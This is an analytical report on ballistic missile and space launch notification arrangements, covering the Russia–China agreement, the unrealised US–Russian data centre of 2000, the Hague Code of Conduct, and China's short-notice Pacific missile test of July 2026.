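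A notice must go out between 30 days and 24 hours before the launch and remains valid for 14 days. It gives the category of rocket, the launch area, the date and the time. For a launch at sea, the sender may simply name a body of water or a quadrant of the ocean, a rule taken from the 1988 agreement. A missile notice adds the expected impact area, and a space launch notice adds the azimuth, the rocket's initial compass bearing. One notice can cover a group of missiles launched within an hour of one another.

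The sender must also confirm the launch within 48 hours after it takes place, whereas the 1988 agreement requires no confirmation. A confirmation comes too late to help a radar crew, but it lets the receiving country match each launch it detected with a message and ask about any that don't match.

Each side may also leave some missile launches unannounced. Alberque and colleagues put the allowance at one launch during the first five years and two a year after that. According to other accounts of the Russian text, a side could withhold notice "in exceptional cases" during the first five years, with no set number, and at most twice a year after that. Those accounts are more plausible because the rule they describe tightens as the two countries gain experience, while the study's version loosens. Either way, the allowance is now probably two a year. Space launches seem to have no such exemption.

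The exemption makes the notices less useful for warning. If Russia's radars detect a missile from China that Beijing has not announced, the radar crew cannot tell whether it is a permitted secret test, a launch that China should have announced, or an attack. A state is also most likely to withhold notice of its newest missile, whose flight the other side's crews have never seen. The danger is limited because these tests involve only one or two missiles, and no state would start a nuclear war with so few.

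Alberque and colleagues also object that the idea of a directional missile test is becoming irrelevant. In 2021 China tested a system that sends a weapon part of the way around the Earth in orbit, so it could strike Russia after setting off in the opposite direction. Their objection holds for orbital weapons, but an ordinary ballistic missile still takes close to the shortest route to its target. For these missiles, the compass list still identifies the launches most likely to alarm the other side.

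On 15 December 2020, the day before the agreement was due to expire, the two defence ministers signed a protocol by video link to extend it for ten years. China's State Council described the protocol as effective from that day. Russia's lower house ratified it in October 2021, according to TASS's *Russia's lower house extends ballistic missile launch notification deal with China*. In December 2021 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it had just come into effect, in a statement reported by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2021). The most likely explanation for the two dates is that the militaries kept exchanging notices while the lawyers finished their work. Outsiders cannot confirm this because Article 9 keeps all the notices confidential.

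### A warning centre in Moscow

The American and Russian plans of 2000 went beyond notices. Both governments had worried about the state of Russia's warning system since the Norwegian rocket of 1995. A Pentagon official told reporters in June 2000 that Washington had decided in August 1998 to propose sharing early-warning data (briefing reproduced in FAS 2000). Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced the idea on 2 September 1998, and officials took more than a year and a half to turn it into a detailed text.

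In the meantime, American and Russian officers had a trial run at a temporary joint centre in Colorado Springs during the change of millennium, when people feared that computers would misread the year 2000. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the permanent centre as a successor to the temporary one.

Clinton and Putin signed the agreement for that permanent centre in Moscow on 4 June 2000. Its preamble, in the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), refers to the need to minimise the consequences of a false warning of missile attack. The Joint Data Exchange Center was to operate around the clock, with 16 Americans, 19 Russians and 62 Russian support staff. Sixteen Americans are enough to keep about three on duty at any hour.

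The Center would have shared information about launches after they were detected, whereas a launch notice is sent beforehand. Officers from each country would have passed on what their satellites and radars detected: the time, the general class of missile, the launch area, the azimuth, and the expected place and time of impact. Reports on space launch vehicles would have left out the impact. A Russian officer who saw a puzzling track could have compared it with American data and questioned an American colleague in the same room.

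The coverage was to grow in three phases.

| Phase | Ballistic missile launches to report |
|---|---|
| One | American and Russian ICBMs and SLBMs |
| Two | All detected launches with a range above 1,500 km or a peak height above 500 km |
| Three | All detected launches with a range above 500 km or a peak height above 500 km |

By the end of phase three, the Center would also have covered missile and space launches by other countries, under certain conditions. The height limit was meant to include steep flights that cover little ground. Norway's 1995 rocket climbed to three times that limit. It was neither a weapon nor a satellite launcher, so the rules might not strictly have required a report, but two officers sitting side by side could have compared their information on a flight like that.

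Having Russians in the room would have helped answer questions about a single odd launch. It would have done less to address the concern, raised by Forden and his co-authors, that Moscow might not trust American data in a crisis.

### The companion memorandum

On 16 December 2000 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov signed a second memorandum in Brussels, on notifying each other before and after launches. The advance notices were to go to the Center, so that officers could compare each detected launch with a list of planned ones. Bleek (2001), in *U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal*, described the memorandum's aim as reducing the chance of a false warning of strategic attack.

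Both governments presented the agreement's breadth as an advantage, calling it a "more comprehensive system" of notices in a joint statement published at the time by International Information Programs, an American government information service. The agreement covered all space launches, even those from other countries' territory, and provided for warnings when either side forced a satellite out of orbit or ran an experiment in space that could disturb early-warning radars. A notice would go out between 30 days and 24 hours before a four-day launch window, and the sender could extend the window with an hour's warning. Another notice was due within 48 hours after the launch. A single notice could cover several missiles if the notice after launch covered the same ones.

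The memorandum's coverage is less clear. Alberque and colleagues write that notices were due for missiles that travel more than 500 km *and* climb above 500 km, but they use *or* when describing phase three of the Center. A missile fired for maximum range climbs to roughly a quarter of the distance it covers, so one that climbs to 500 km normally flies about 2,000 km. The memorandum would therefore have left out most missiles with ranges between 500 and 2,000 km under "and", but included them under "or". Since the memorandum existed to supply the Center with information, "or" is the more likely reading.

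### Why neither plan started

In July 2000 the two governments agreed to work towards opening the Center "within the year", according to the Public Papers of the Presidents (2000). After George W. Bush took office in January 2001, talks on carrying out both memoranda stalled.

Some of the obstacles were practical. The memorandum on the Center had provisions on funding, equipment and liability, but it needed a further agreement to put it into effect. The *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Funding Procedures* (2000), issued on the day of signing and reproduced in the Public Papers of the Presidents, made all the two sides' financial obligations subject to the availability of funds, so neither had firmly promised to pay. Another statement settled the personal status of American staff by giving them the privileges of embassy personnel, but it apparently left other matters unresolved, and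 the talks ran into disputes over money, tax and liability. An American office on Russian soil raises questions such as whether Russia may tax the equipment that the Americans bring in and who pays if someone is hurt while installing it.

Missile defence was the deeper obstacle. Russia had promoted openness about missile launches partly to weaken the American case for missile defence. Bush gave missile defence priority over reducing risk jointly with Moscow. Russia then refused to carry out the December memorandum as long as the United States and NATO went ahead with missile defence in Europe. The two governments took up the Center again under President Obama but made little progress, and they dropped the effort after Russia violated the INF Treaty.

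The practical disputes seem to be the lesser cause. Officials routinely settle tax and liability questions for embassies and military bases, and in this case they had more than a decade to do so. The temporary centre in Colorado Springs avoided most of the legal questions because it was in the United States and closed soon after opening, but it showed that American and Russian officers could share warning data when both governments wanted them to.

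Under Article 19 of the *Memorandum of Agreement* (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2000), the memorandum took effect on the day it was signed and was to last ten years. Unless the two governments agreed to extend it, it expired on 4 June 2010 with the Center still unopened.

At the April 2008 meeting where Putin described his efforts with China, Bush said he worried that a missile test could lead to a misunderstanding and a nuclear war. The two presidents hoped for some arrangement, but Alberque and colleagues found no evidence of one. Russia reached its agreement with China eighteen months later.

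### The five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Trigger | Lead time | Contents | Exemptions | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet agreement, 1988 | Any ICBM or SLBM launch | At least 24 hours; valid for four days | Date, launch area, impact area | Shorter-range missiles, cruise missiles, space launch vehicles | In force |
| India–Pakistan agreement, 2005 | Flight test of a surface-to-surface ballistic missile | At least three days before a five-day window | Dates of the window; statement that the test respects the border distances | Cruise, air-defence and anti-satellite missiles; SLBMs from submerged submarines | In force, with complaints of late and missing notices |
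| Russia–China agreement, 2009 | Ballistic missile with a range above 2,000 km in a listed direction; any space launch | 24 hours to 30 days; confirmation within 48 hours after launch | Category, launch area, date, time; impact area or azimuth | Other directions; probably two missile launches a year | Extended to December 2030 |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, June 2000 | Launch detected by either side's sensors | None; data follow detection | Time, class, launch area, azimuth; for missiles, place and time of impact | Shorter-range missiles, until the later phases | Never opened |
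| Companion memorandum, December 2000 | Missiles above the range and height limits; any space launch | 24 hours to 30 days before a four-day window; another notice within 48 hours after launch | Planned launches, then completed ones; several allowed in one notice | Missiles below the limits | Never put into use |

### Do narrow agreements last?

Alberque and colleagues conclude that "modest and clearly defined" agreements between two countries have lasted, while broad and intrusive systems often fail because the parties' security interests don't overlap enough. The table seems to support this conclusion, since the three simpler agreements are still in force and neither ambitious plan started.

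The link between scope and failure is weaker than it looks. If scope made no difference and two of the five arrangements failed at random, they would be the two most ambitious ones one time in ten. But the Center and the companion memorandum were a single project. The same two governments negotiated both in the same year, and the same dispute ended both. If they count as one case, there is one failure among four, and it would be the most ambitious plan by chance one time in four. The successes aren't independent either, because the Russia–China agreement borrowed from the 1988 text and Russia is a party to both.

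"Narrow" can also mean several things. The Russia–China agreement covers more types of rocket than the 1988 agreement and requires a second message after each launch, yet it has lasted. START I, with its telemetry rules, was far more intrusive than any of the agreements in force today, and it stayed in force until it expired in 2009. NATO and Russia built a system for sharing live radar data on aircraft, with coordination centres in Warsaw and Moscow. They declared it operational in 2011 and abandoned it in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

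Even modest agreements can fail. A 1998 agreement between the American and Chinese defence ministries requires little more than an annual meeting on safety at sea, and China has repeatedly suspended the talks during political disputes.

Whether a notice agreement was kept separate from larger disputes explains the record at least as well. SALT II's notice rule failed along with the treaty, while the 1988 rule, which negotiators had taken out of START, outlived both START treaties. The plans of 2000 were tied from the start to the argument over missile defence. If this explanation is right, the companion memorandum could have survived had Moscow agreed to treat it purely as a safety matter, because it needed no new building and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers could have carried its messages. But Moscow refused, and there is no broad notice agreement unconnected to other disputes with which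 to test one explanation against the other.

An agreement's survival is also an imperfect measure of its success. All three surviving agreements keep their notices secret, so outsiders know little more than that the texts remain in force. The India–Pakistan agreement renews automatically every five years unless one side objects, whether or not notices arrive on time.

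## The Hague Code of Conduct and its pre-launch notices

The arrangements described so far each connect two governments, but under the Hague Code of Conduct, a state that plans a launch can notify every other member at once. Ninety-three states founded the Code in November 2002, and 145 now belong to it. The founders meant it chiefly to slow the spread of missiles, with launch notices as one part of that effort, which helps explain why the notice rule is so loose.

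### From export controls to a code

In 1987 seven industrial countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal group that restricts exports of missile technology. *Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct* (Van Diepen, 2022) credits these controls with helping to end Argentina's Condor missile programme in 1990 and with stalling Libya's. Van Diepen oversaw missile non-proliferation policy at the US State Department from 1991 to 2006, so he is partly assessing his own work. By the mid-1990s the remaining buyers had turned to suppliers outside the group, especially North Korea and firms in China, or were learning to build missiles themselves. Export controls could do little about countries that no longer needed parts from MTCR members, and in August 1998 North Korea launched a Taepodong-1 rocket over Japan.

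Diplomats began to look for ways to reduce the demand for missiles as well as the supply. Earlier, bolder proposals had failed. In 1987 the Soviet Union suggested extending the INF Treaty to the whole world, but the United States was not interested. Canada wanted a global ban on medium-range missiles, but by the time MTCR members met in Switzerland to discuss it in 1995, no other member supported it. In 1999 several European members made more modest proposals, including a shared system of launch notices and a British idea for a politically binding code of conduct. Around the middle of that year the United States stopped opposing such proposals and started working with the Europeans on a single text based on the British one.

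### Russia's Global Control System

President Yeltsin proposed a larger scheme, the Global Control System, at the G8 summit in Cologne in June 1999. Russian officials gave more details at two conferences in Moscow, in March 2000 and February 2001. *Global Control System* (Pikayev 2001) describes a plan to bring almost everything governments were doing about missile proliferation into one structure, with a body to coordinate it. The plan had room for the MTCR and even for the rival code of conduct. It also included rewards for countries that gave up their missiles, possibly including discounted satellite launches by MTCR members.

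The most developed part of the plan dealt with launch notices. Fedorov (2002), in *The Global Control System and the International Code of Conduct*, set it beside the draft code. Compared with the text that states adopted later that year, the differences are these:

| Feature | Global Control System | Hague Code as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Launches covered | Space launches; missiles with a range or peak height above 500 km | Ballistic missile and space launches, with no range given |
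| Timing | Notices before and after launch | Notice before launch; yearly totals |
| Contents | Country, date, time, class, launch area, impact area, single or multiple launch | Class, launch window, launch area, direction |
| Checking | International monitoring of launches; a shared data centre | None |
| Rewards for giving up missiles | Security assurances and help with space programmes | One line in the preamble on possible cooperation |
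| Setting | United Nations | Members' own meetings |
| Legal form | Meant to be binding | Political commitment |

The 500 km limits match those planned for the last phase of the Joint Data Exchange Center. According to Pikayev, Russia was interested in an international missile data centre, probably built on the Joint Data Exchange Center. A radar crew would have learned more from a Russian-style notice than from one under the Code, because the Russian-style notice would have included the hour of launch and the area of impact.

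But Russia also used the plan to argue against American missile defence. Fedorov quotes Andrey Efimov, a Russian foreign ministry official, who called it a constructive alternative to an American national missile defence. The United States suspected this motive and feared that the plan would undermine the MTCR. It stayed away from both Moscow conferences, although its closest allies attended, and the Arms Control Association reported that in 2001 it was the only MTCR member to decline. Attendance still grew, from 48 states at the first conference to more than 70 at the second. Pikayev thought the conferences were useful because they brought together countries that regarded one another as missile threats. He blamed the lack of specific results more on the plan's breadth than on the American boycott.

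### Why the shorter text won

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) drafted the code themselves because they wanted quick results, according to Ahlström's *Non-proliferation of ballistic missiles*, a SIPRI account of the 2002 talks. They did not expect quick results from the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and no other international body had the technical knowledge. Some members doubted that the MTCR should write the text, since many outsiders considered it a discriminatory club. The Dutch chair prepared a draft, which the members agreed on in October 2000 and revised in September 2001. They then gave it to European governments, which were to persuade the remaining countries to support it.

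From that point, two rules protected the draft by requiring consensus for any amendment and setting a date by which the code would be launched. The European Union set itself a deadline of the end of 2002. France hosted 86 states in February and Spain hosted 96 in June, but neither meeting was a formal negotiation. Denmark then consulted governments for another five months and issued a final text, which states could accept or reject. The process had taken three years since the MTCR took up the idea at a meeting in October 1999.

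The content was modest for similar reasons. Van Diepen writes that the drafters avoided a treaty because it would have needed verification rules, which are hard to negotiate, and ratification, which is hard to obtain. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, noted that MTCR members could not credibly ask others to accept limits they would refuse themselves, which ruled out a ban on ballistic missiles. Almost nobody liked a section on rewards for states that gave up missile or space rocket programmes, and France deleted it before the June meeting.

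The drafters also cut back the notice clause. Ahlström reports that they first planned to copy, almost unchanged, the US–Russian memorandum of December 2000 on notices before and after launches. When the United States and Russia failed to put that memorandum into practice, the drafters instead wrote a general sentence that members could develop. The Code therefore lacks the memorandum's 24-hour minimum for notice before launch and its second notice after launch.

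Russia joined the Code even though it had its own plan, the Global Control System. Its representatives still mentioned that plan in 2002, but no government took it further that year.

### What members promise

The Code's text, reproduced in *Key documents about the HCoC* by the French research institute Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique, opens with broad commitments. Members promise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce their stocks of them "where possible". At the founding conference John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said the United States did not regard this as limiting its right to do what its security required.

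The more concrete duties concern transparency. Every year each member outlines its policy on ballistic missiles and, separately, its policy on space launch vehicles and its land launch sites. The Code lists details about particular missiles or test sites as examples of openness, but a member may leave them out. According to Van Diepen, the drafters asked for "policies" rather than "programmes" so that a country with no missiles would still have something to declare.

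Members also report how many missiles and space rockets of each general class they launched in the previous year, "as declared in conformity with the pre-launch notification mechanism". Read literally, this yearly total includes only launches the member had already announced, so it would not reveal an unannounced launch.

The Code lists four items for a pre-launch notice: the generic class of the missile or rocket, the planned window, the launch area and the planned direction. Because the class is generic, a government can write "ICBM" without naming the model.

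Visits to launch sites are the weakest of the measures. Members need only "consider" inviting international observers, and the host decides how much they see. The clause covers only space launch sites, not missile test ranges. Fedorov's summary of the draft mentions visits to missile test sites, which suggests that either the drafters narrowed the clause in 2002 or he summarised it loosely.

The Code also states that these measures do not justify the programmes they apply to. Some MTCR members had worried that a government might join, announce its tests on time and then present its missiles as internationally approved. Ahlström questioned this reasoning, since no general rule made missiles illegitimate.

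### A notice on its way through Vienna

At the founding conference, the members made Austria their "immediate central contact". The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Welcome Package* (2024) explains that a state joins by sending a diplomatic note to the Austrian foreign ministry. Austria also manages the online platform where members post their declarations and notices.

If Japan planned to launch a satellite from the southern island of Tanegashima on 10 November, an official would fill in the fields that the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique (2023) lists for a pre-launch notice.

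| Field | Named in the Code's text? | The invented notice |
|---|---|---|
| HCoC number | No | A reference number |
| General class | Yes | Space launch vehicle |
| Launch area | Yes | Tanegashima |
| Launch window | Yes | 10 to 17 November |
| Planned direction | Yes | South-east |
| Single or multiple launches | No | Single |
| Additional information | No | Left blank |

A Japanese official uploads the notice once, and the other 144 members can read it on the platform. In 1995 Norway had to write to every embassy in Oslo to reach a similar audience. Japan doesn't have to decide which countries might be alarmed.

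Each receiving government decides what to do with a notice. A country without missile-warning radars may just file it. A country with them needs to pass it to the radar crews, but the Code has no rule about that step or about having someone on duty to read the platform. If the notice reaches a crew, they can check the rocket's class, origin and general direction against its track. The notice gives a launch window of several days rather than an hour, and no area of impact. The missing impact area matters more for missile tests than for satellite launches. Without the impact coordinates that the 1988 agreement requires, a false notice would give better cover to a missile fired on roughly the announced heading.

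### What the text leaves open

The Code sets no deadline for pre-launch notices and no maximum length for the launch window. Members should send their notices as early as possible, according to the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), but a notice posted an hour before launch would still comply. The 41 governments that appealed in August 2026 for at least a day's notice were all members of the Code.

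The Code also leaves unclear which missiles count. Ahlström writes that borrowing the MTCR's definitions, which rest on range and payload, was not politically feasible and would have led to long technical arguments. The drafters also feared that a precise definition would become "a trap for the innocent and a signpost to the guilty". The notice clause therefore covers "Ballistic Missile" launches with no minimum range, but the stated purpose of its section concerns missiles capable of delivering weapons of mass destruction, so a member can decide for itself that a short-range missile with a conventional warhead falls outside it. The clause also applies to "launches and test flights", which taken literally includes missiles fired in war, though an attacker is unlikely to warn 144 governments first.

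The Code is also unclear about research rockets. Ahlström was unsure whether it covers them, because it mentions only ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles, and the MTCR treats research rockets as a separate class. A strict reader could conclude that another launch like Norway's in 1995 would need no notice.

Partly reusable rockets have created another ambiguity. The annual reporting rules apply to "expendable" space launch vehicles, a word that excluded the American space shuttle in 2002. Rockets such as SpaceX's Falcon 9 now land and reuse their first stage but discard the second, so it is unclear whether they are expendable. The notice clause does not contain the word, so a Falcon 9 launch needs a notice even if it might not count toward the yearly total.

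SIPRI notes that the Code has no mechanism for verifying declarations or notifications. Unlike the United States and Russia, most members have no warning satellites and depend on the few that do to spot an unannounced launch and report it. The Code provides for members to set up a voluntary procedure for raising questions about a declaration or programme, but it sets no penalty for failing to report.

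Outsiders can't check either, because only members can use the platform. That exclusion could, however, give governments a reason to join. India belongs to the Code and has no launch-notification agreement with China, so China would start receiving Indian notices if it subscribed, as Alberque and colleagues point out.

### Who has joined, and who sends notices

Membership grew quickly at first, to 101 states by January 2003 and 128 by February 2008, but growth has almost stopped since. Somalia became the 143rd member in February 2020, São Tomé and Príncipe the 144th in August 2023 and Qatar the 145th in March 2024, according to the project website of the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique. Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026) gives a total of 140, but the governments' own *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile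 Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Foreign Ministry, and the Fondation's June 2026 newsletter both give 145.

China, North Korea, Iran, Israel and Pakistan remain outside the Code. In 2002 China objected to the transparency measures. Israel also rejected them, saying they would harm its security and did not suit the politics of the Middle East. Pakistan complained that the Code covered ballistic missiles but not cruise missiles. Brazil, the only MTCR member that did not join in 2002, and India both disliked the way the text treats civilian space rockets and military missiles as closely related. They feared this would hamper cooperation on space.

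The Code bars members from helping missile programmes in states that develop weapons of mass destruction in breach of their treaty obligations. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they have no obligations under it to breach. Ahlström explains the wording as an effort to let such states take part. None of the three joined at the time, but India did in 2016.

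Members of the Code have not always sent notices. Russia suspended its notices under the Code in 2008, and the United States, a founding member, began sending its own only in 2010. For a time, neither of the two largest missile powers was announcing launches to the other members, although both continued to notify each other under the 1988 agreement. Countries with no other source of this information lost out. The Fondation now describes both as fulfilling their commitments under the Code alongside the 1988 agreement. It is not a neutral source, because its project on the Code is funded by the European Union and exists to promote the Code, and it gives no figures to support the statement.

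Because the notices aren't public, outsiders can't calculate what share of launches members announce, or how early. Attendance at the annual meetings is a rough measure of members' interest. NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* records 67 delegations in 2014 and 63 in 2015, the latter fewer than half the members. Many of the absent members probably have no missiles or rockets and little to discuss.

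### Has the Code failed?

The code is easy to criticise for its membership. Its drafters wanted above all to reach countries that were building long-range missiles. Ahlström counted six of them in 2002 (India, Iran, Iraq, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan), and none had joined. Among the states whose participation mattered most, only Libya had. He called the result a "qualified success". More than twenty years later, four of the nine nuclear-armed states are still outside the code, including China and North Korea, whose tests most often alarm their neighbours in the Pacific.

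Van Diepen defends the Code by measuring it against its drafters' goals. They wanted something quick that every country could carry out, without weakening export controls or making suspect missile programmes seem respectable, and he says they achieved this. The Code was also the first widely accepted instrument against ballistic missile proliferation, and governments reused its method for the Proliferation Security Initiative of 2003 and a 2006 initiative against nuclear terrorism. His description of the drafting is fair, but the drafters chose these goals themselves, and getting China or Pakistan to sign was not among them.

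SIPRI's figures provide little evidence that the Code itself persuaded any state to give up missiles. At least 27 states had ballistic missiles in 2022, compared with 34 when the Code began. But several governments in eastern Europe were already scrapping old Soviet missiles around that time, mostly with American help, and the number of missile types in service has risen considerably since.

The stronger case for the Code is that it sets a standard. The UN General Assembly passed resolutions supporting it ten times between 2004 and 2022. In December 2020, 176 states voted in favour when only 143 belonged, so at least 33 governments endorsed a code they had not joined. The 2022 vote was lower, with 167 in favour and two against. Nakamitsu (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, called the Code "a unique and important tool" in *Annual meeting of subscribing States to the Hague Code of Conduct*.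 Endorsing the Code demands little of a government, but its list of four items has become the usual description of a decent launch notice, and the 41 governments repeated it almost word for word when they appealed for earlier warnings in 2026.

Ahlström wondered whether a longer and more open negotiation would have brought in more of the holdouts. India eventually accepted the text with the provisions it had rejected still in it, which suggests that patience could work as well. China and Israel objected to transparency itself, so longer talks might have won them over only by removing the launch notices, the Code's most useful part.

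Critics are right that the Code has failed at its main purpose, curbing the spread of missiles, but they are too harsh on its pre-launch notices. These give over a hundred governments that have no bilateral notification agreement a simple way to learn of launches by the United States, Russia, France, Britain and India, though only members know how reliably they do so.

### Cruise missiles and the 2026 meeting

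The Code's drafters knew in 2002 that cruise missiles could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but left them out because including them might have delayed the Code's launch. Alberque and colleagues now recommend widening the Code's definitions to cover cruise missiles and improving compliance. In February 2026, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026), the Austrian foreign ministry, Uruguay's mission in Vienna and the Fondation held a workshop on the challenge from cruise missiles, drones and light aircraft, none of which the Code covers. An earlier VCDNP paper, *The Hague Code of Conduct*, argues that Europe has urgent needs since the INF Treaty ended and that South and East Asia could also benefit from the Code's measures.

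Wider coverage would address the objection Pakistan gave in 2002, though Pakistan might still not join. It would also build up a record of past notices, which Pakistan lacked when a stray Indian BrahMos missile crashed there in 2022.

Extending the Code to cruise missiles would be difficult in practice. A cruise missile flies low, often below a distant radar's horizon, and its small engine is much harder for a satellite to see than a rocket's plume. Members would therefore find it harder to detect an unannounced test, and the Code already relies on them for checking. Cruise missiles also come in many sizes, and most carry ordinary explosives, so members would need the sort of definition that the drafters avoided. An agreement limited to long-range cruise missiles, or a separate one between neighbours who fear each other's cruise missiles, would be easier to apply.

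The Code is hard to change because its members decide everything, including amendments, by consensus of those present. Any government present can block a proposal, and several members build cruise missiles that they may prefer to test unannounced.

The members held their 25th annual meeting in Vienna on 28 and 29 May 2026. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC* (2026) reports that they adopted a press release reaffirming the Code's central place and expressing deep concern about the spread and use of ballistic missiles in several conflicts. At the meeting, which works by consensus, the European Union condemned missile strikes on Ukraine by Russia, a member of the Code. Jordan took over the chair from Uruguay, and Ghana is due to follow in 2027, the Code's 25th anniversary year. For the first time, the outgoing, current and next chairs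 will work together. The account mentions no decision on cruise missiles, a deadline for notices or a definition of the missiles covered.

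## China's ad hoc notices and the 2026 Pacific missile test

China has not joined the Hague Code and has no launch-notice agreement with the United States. In September 2024 and again on 6 July 2026, it sent ad hoc notices before long-range missile tests over the Pacific, deciding each time whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. The second notice led 41 governments to ask every country to give at least 24 hours' notice.

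### Two flights into the Pacific

On 25 September 2024 China fired an ICBM more than 11,000 km, its first ICBM test over the Pacific since 1980. It said it had told "relevant countries" beforehand. Alberque and colleagues list the recipients that news reports named: the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. The missile came down near French Polynesia, a French territory, which complained that nobody had told it. If the list is right, the French government received the warning but did not pass it on to the territory. Norway's 1995 note had also stalled within the government that received it.

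China fired the second missile from a nuclear submarine at 12:01 pm Beijing time on 6 July 2026. It did not name the type. Taiwan identified the missile as a JL-2, while a military expert quoted by China's state-run tabloid Global Times thought it was probably the newer JL-3. According to *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the missile flew about 7,300 km from the South China Sea and probably crossed parts of the Philippines. Liang (2026), in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*, places the landing between Kiribati and Tuvalu. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique cites Taiwanese sources who put it about 300 km east of Tonga, but that is some 9,000 km from the South China Sea, too far for the flight CSIS describes.

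Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that China had notified them, Khaliq and Gokce (2026) reported for the Turkish news agency Anadolu. Eurasia Review adds Papua New Guinea to the list. New Zealand's government said the launch came two hours after China informed Pacific nations, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The United States also received notice, but "only a few hours before the launch", a State Department official said in a Reuters report that The Straits Times published as *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test*. The missile left the water at 12:01 a.m. Washington time, so a two-hour notice would have arrived late on the Sunday evening of the Independence Day weekend.

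| | September 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | ICBM | SLBM, either JL-2 or JL-3 |
| Distance | More than 11,000 km | About 7,300 km |
| Governments reported as told | United States, Australia, France, Japan, New Zealand | United States, Australia, Japan, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea |
| Lead time | "In advance", by China's account | About two hours; "a few hours" in some accounts |
| Contents of the notice | Not public | Not public; too little detail, by the American account |
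| Who was left out | French Polynesia, by its own account | Some affected countries, by the American account |

The published lists of countries China notified in 2026 omit the Philippines, which probably lay under the flight path, and Tuvalu and Kiribati, the countries nearest the landing point. China may still have notified them, since New Zealand referred only loosely to Pacific nations. The Philippine defence department called the launch a "reckless display of military power", and Island Times' *Australia joins U.S.-led rebuke of Chinese missile launch* (2026) reported that several Pacific island states criticised China, a key economic partner, more openly than they usually do.

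China's Maritime Safety Administration posted public hazard warnings for 6 July in both the South China Sea and the Bohai Sea, off northern China, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update July 10 2026* (2026). CSIS thinks China may have considered two tests that day, with the missile from the Bohai Sea flying over Japan. Liang reads the warnings as a sign that China cancelled the Bohai Sea launch.

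### Was two hours too short?

Whether two hours was enough depends on what the notice was for. If the aim was to prevent a false alarm, two hours is enough, provided that the message goes straight to the crew at a warning centre. Russia gave the United States only 30 minutes before it fired the Oreshnik at Ukraine, and that notice still had some value. But Washington and Beijing have no counterpart to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and neither has said which office received the July message. If it went to a diplomat on a holiday weekend, two hours may have been very little time.

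Two hours' notice is too short for people near the landing area. A cargo ship travelling at 20 knots covers about 75 km in that time. Mariners depended on the public warnings that China had issued separately, and other governments had hardly any time to ask Beijing questions.

The complaint that the notice gave too little detail is harder to judge, because neither side has published the text. The Bohai Sea warning suggests how a vague notice could cause confusion. A Japanese radar crew that had read both warnings, and otherwise knew only that China would test a missile that day, would have had to expect a launch from either sea. With a notice naming the launch area, the crew would have known which one.

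The State Department also said the notice fell short of "standards adopted by all other P5 nuclear weapon states", the P5 being the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. That is only loosely true. Russia and the United States must give each other 24 hours' notice under the 1988 agreement. France and Britain belong to the Hague Code, which sets no deadline, so a two-hour notice from either would have complied with it.

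### The statement of 11 August

The United States then tried to turn its complaint into a general rule. According to Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), Washington initiated the joint statement that 41 governments, including Latvia's, released at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 11 August. They called on all countries, particularly nuclear-weapon states, to announce launches of ICBMs, SLBMs and space launch vehicles at least 24 hours ahead. They said each notice should give the rocket's generic class, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. They also said governments should clearly warn pilots and sailors, including about where anything will land.

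The four items come from the Hague Code and the 24 hours from the older bilateral rule, so the proposal is stricter than the Code on timing. It would require less than the 1988 agreement, because the notice need not give an impact area, which a warning crew would have to get from the public hazard warnings. The governments do not name China, but they refer to "recent missile testing activity in the Pacific area", and they address the notices to "affected states" without saying how to identify them. A missile that crosses the Philippines and lands near Tuvalu clearly affects both. Whether it affects Japan or the United States, whose warning crews may have to judge it within minutes, depends on whether "affected" is defined by danger or by distance.

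Victoria Nibarger of the State Department, who delivered the statement, went further in her own remarks, saying China had failed to warn all potentially affected countries and had given the rest "only two hours' notice at best", according to Mint's *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Indonesia supported the call but was not one of the 41. The signatories all belonged to the Code already, so the statement showed how many members wanted a deadline but brought in no states from outside the Code.

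### China's reply

China had already answered the first complaint in July. The foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said Beijing had informed the United States and other parties in advance and called the criticism a "typical double standard", since American submarines launch strategic missiles every year (China Daily's *China rejects US criticism over missile test notification* (2026)). Li Chijiang, the disarmament ambassador, gave a fuller reply in Geneva on 11 August, published on the Chinese military's website (China Military's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026)). He described the notice as a goodwill gesture that Washington had answered with "nitpicking", and argued that the Code could not bind China because China had never joined it. According to the Fondation's summary, he also said China's earlier voluntary notices did not oblige it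 to send more. Neither reply, as reported, gives a lead time, so the two-hour figure remains undisputed.

Li said China had conducted only three ICBM tests, the fewest of the five nuclear-weapon states. That is true only if he was counting long flights over the ocean, presumably those of 1980, 2024 and 2026. The count leaves out the more common ICBM tests towards Russia. Alberque and colleagues write that in 2021 China tested more ballistic missiles of all kinds than the rest of the world combined.

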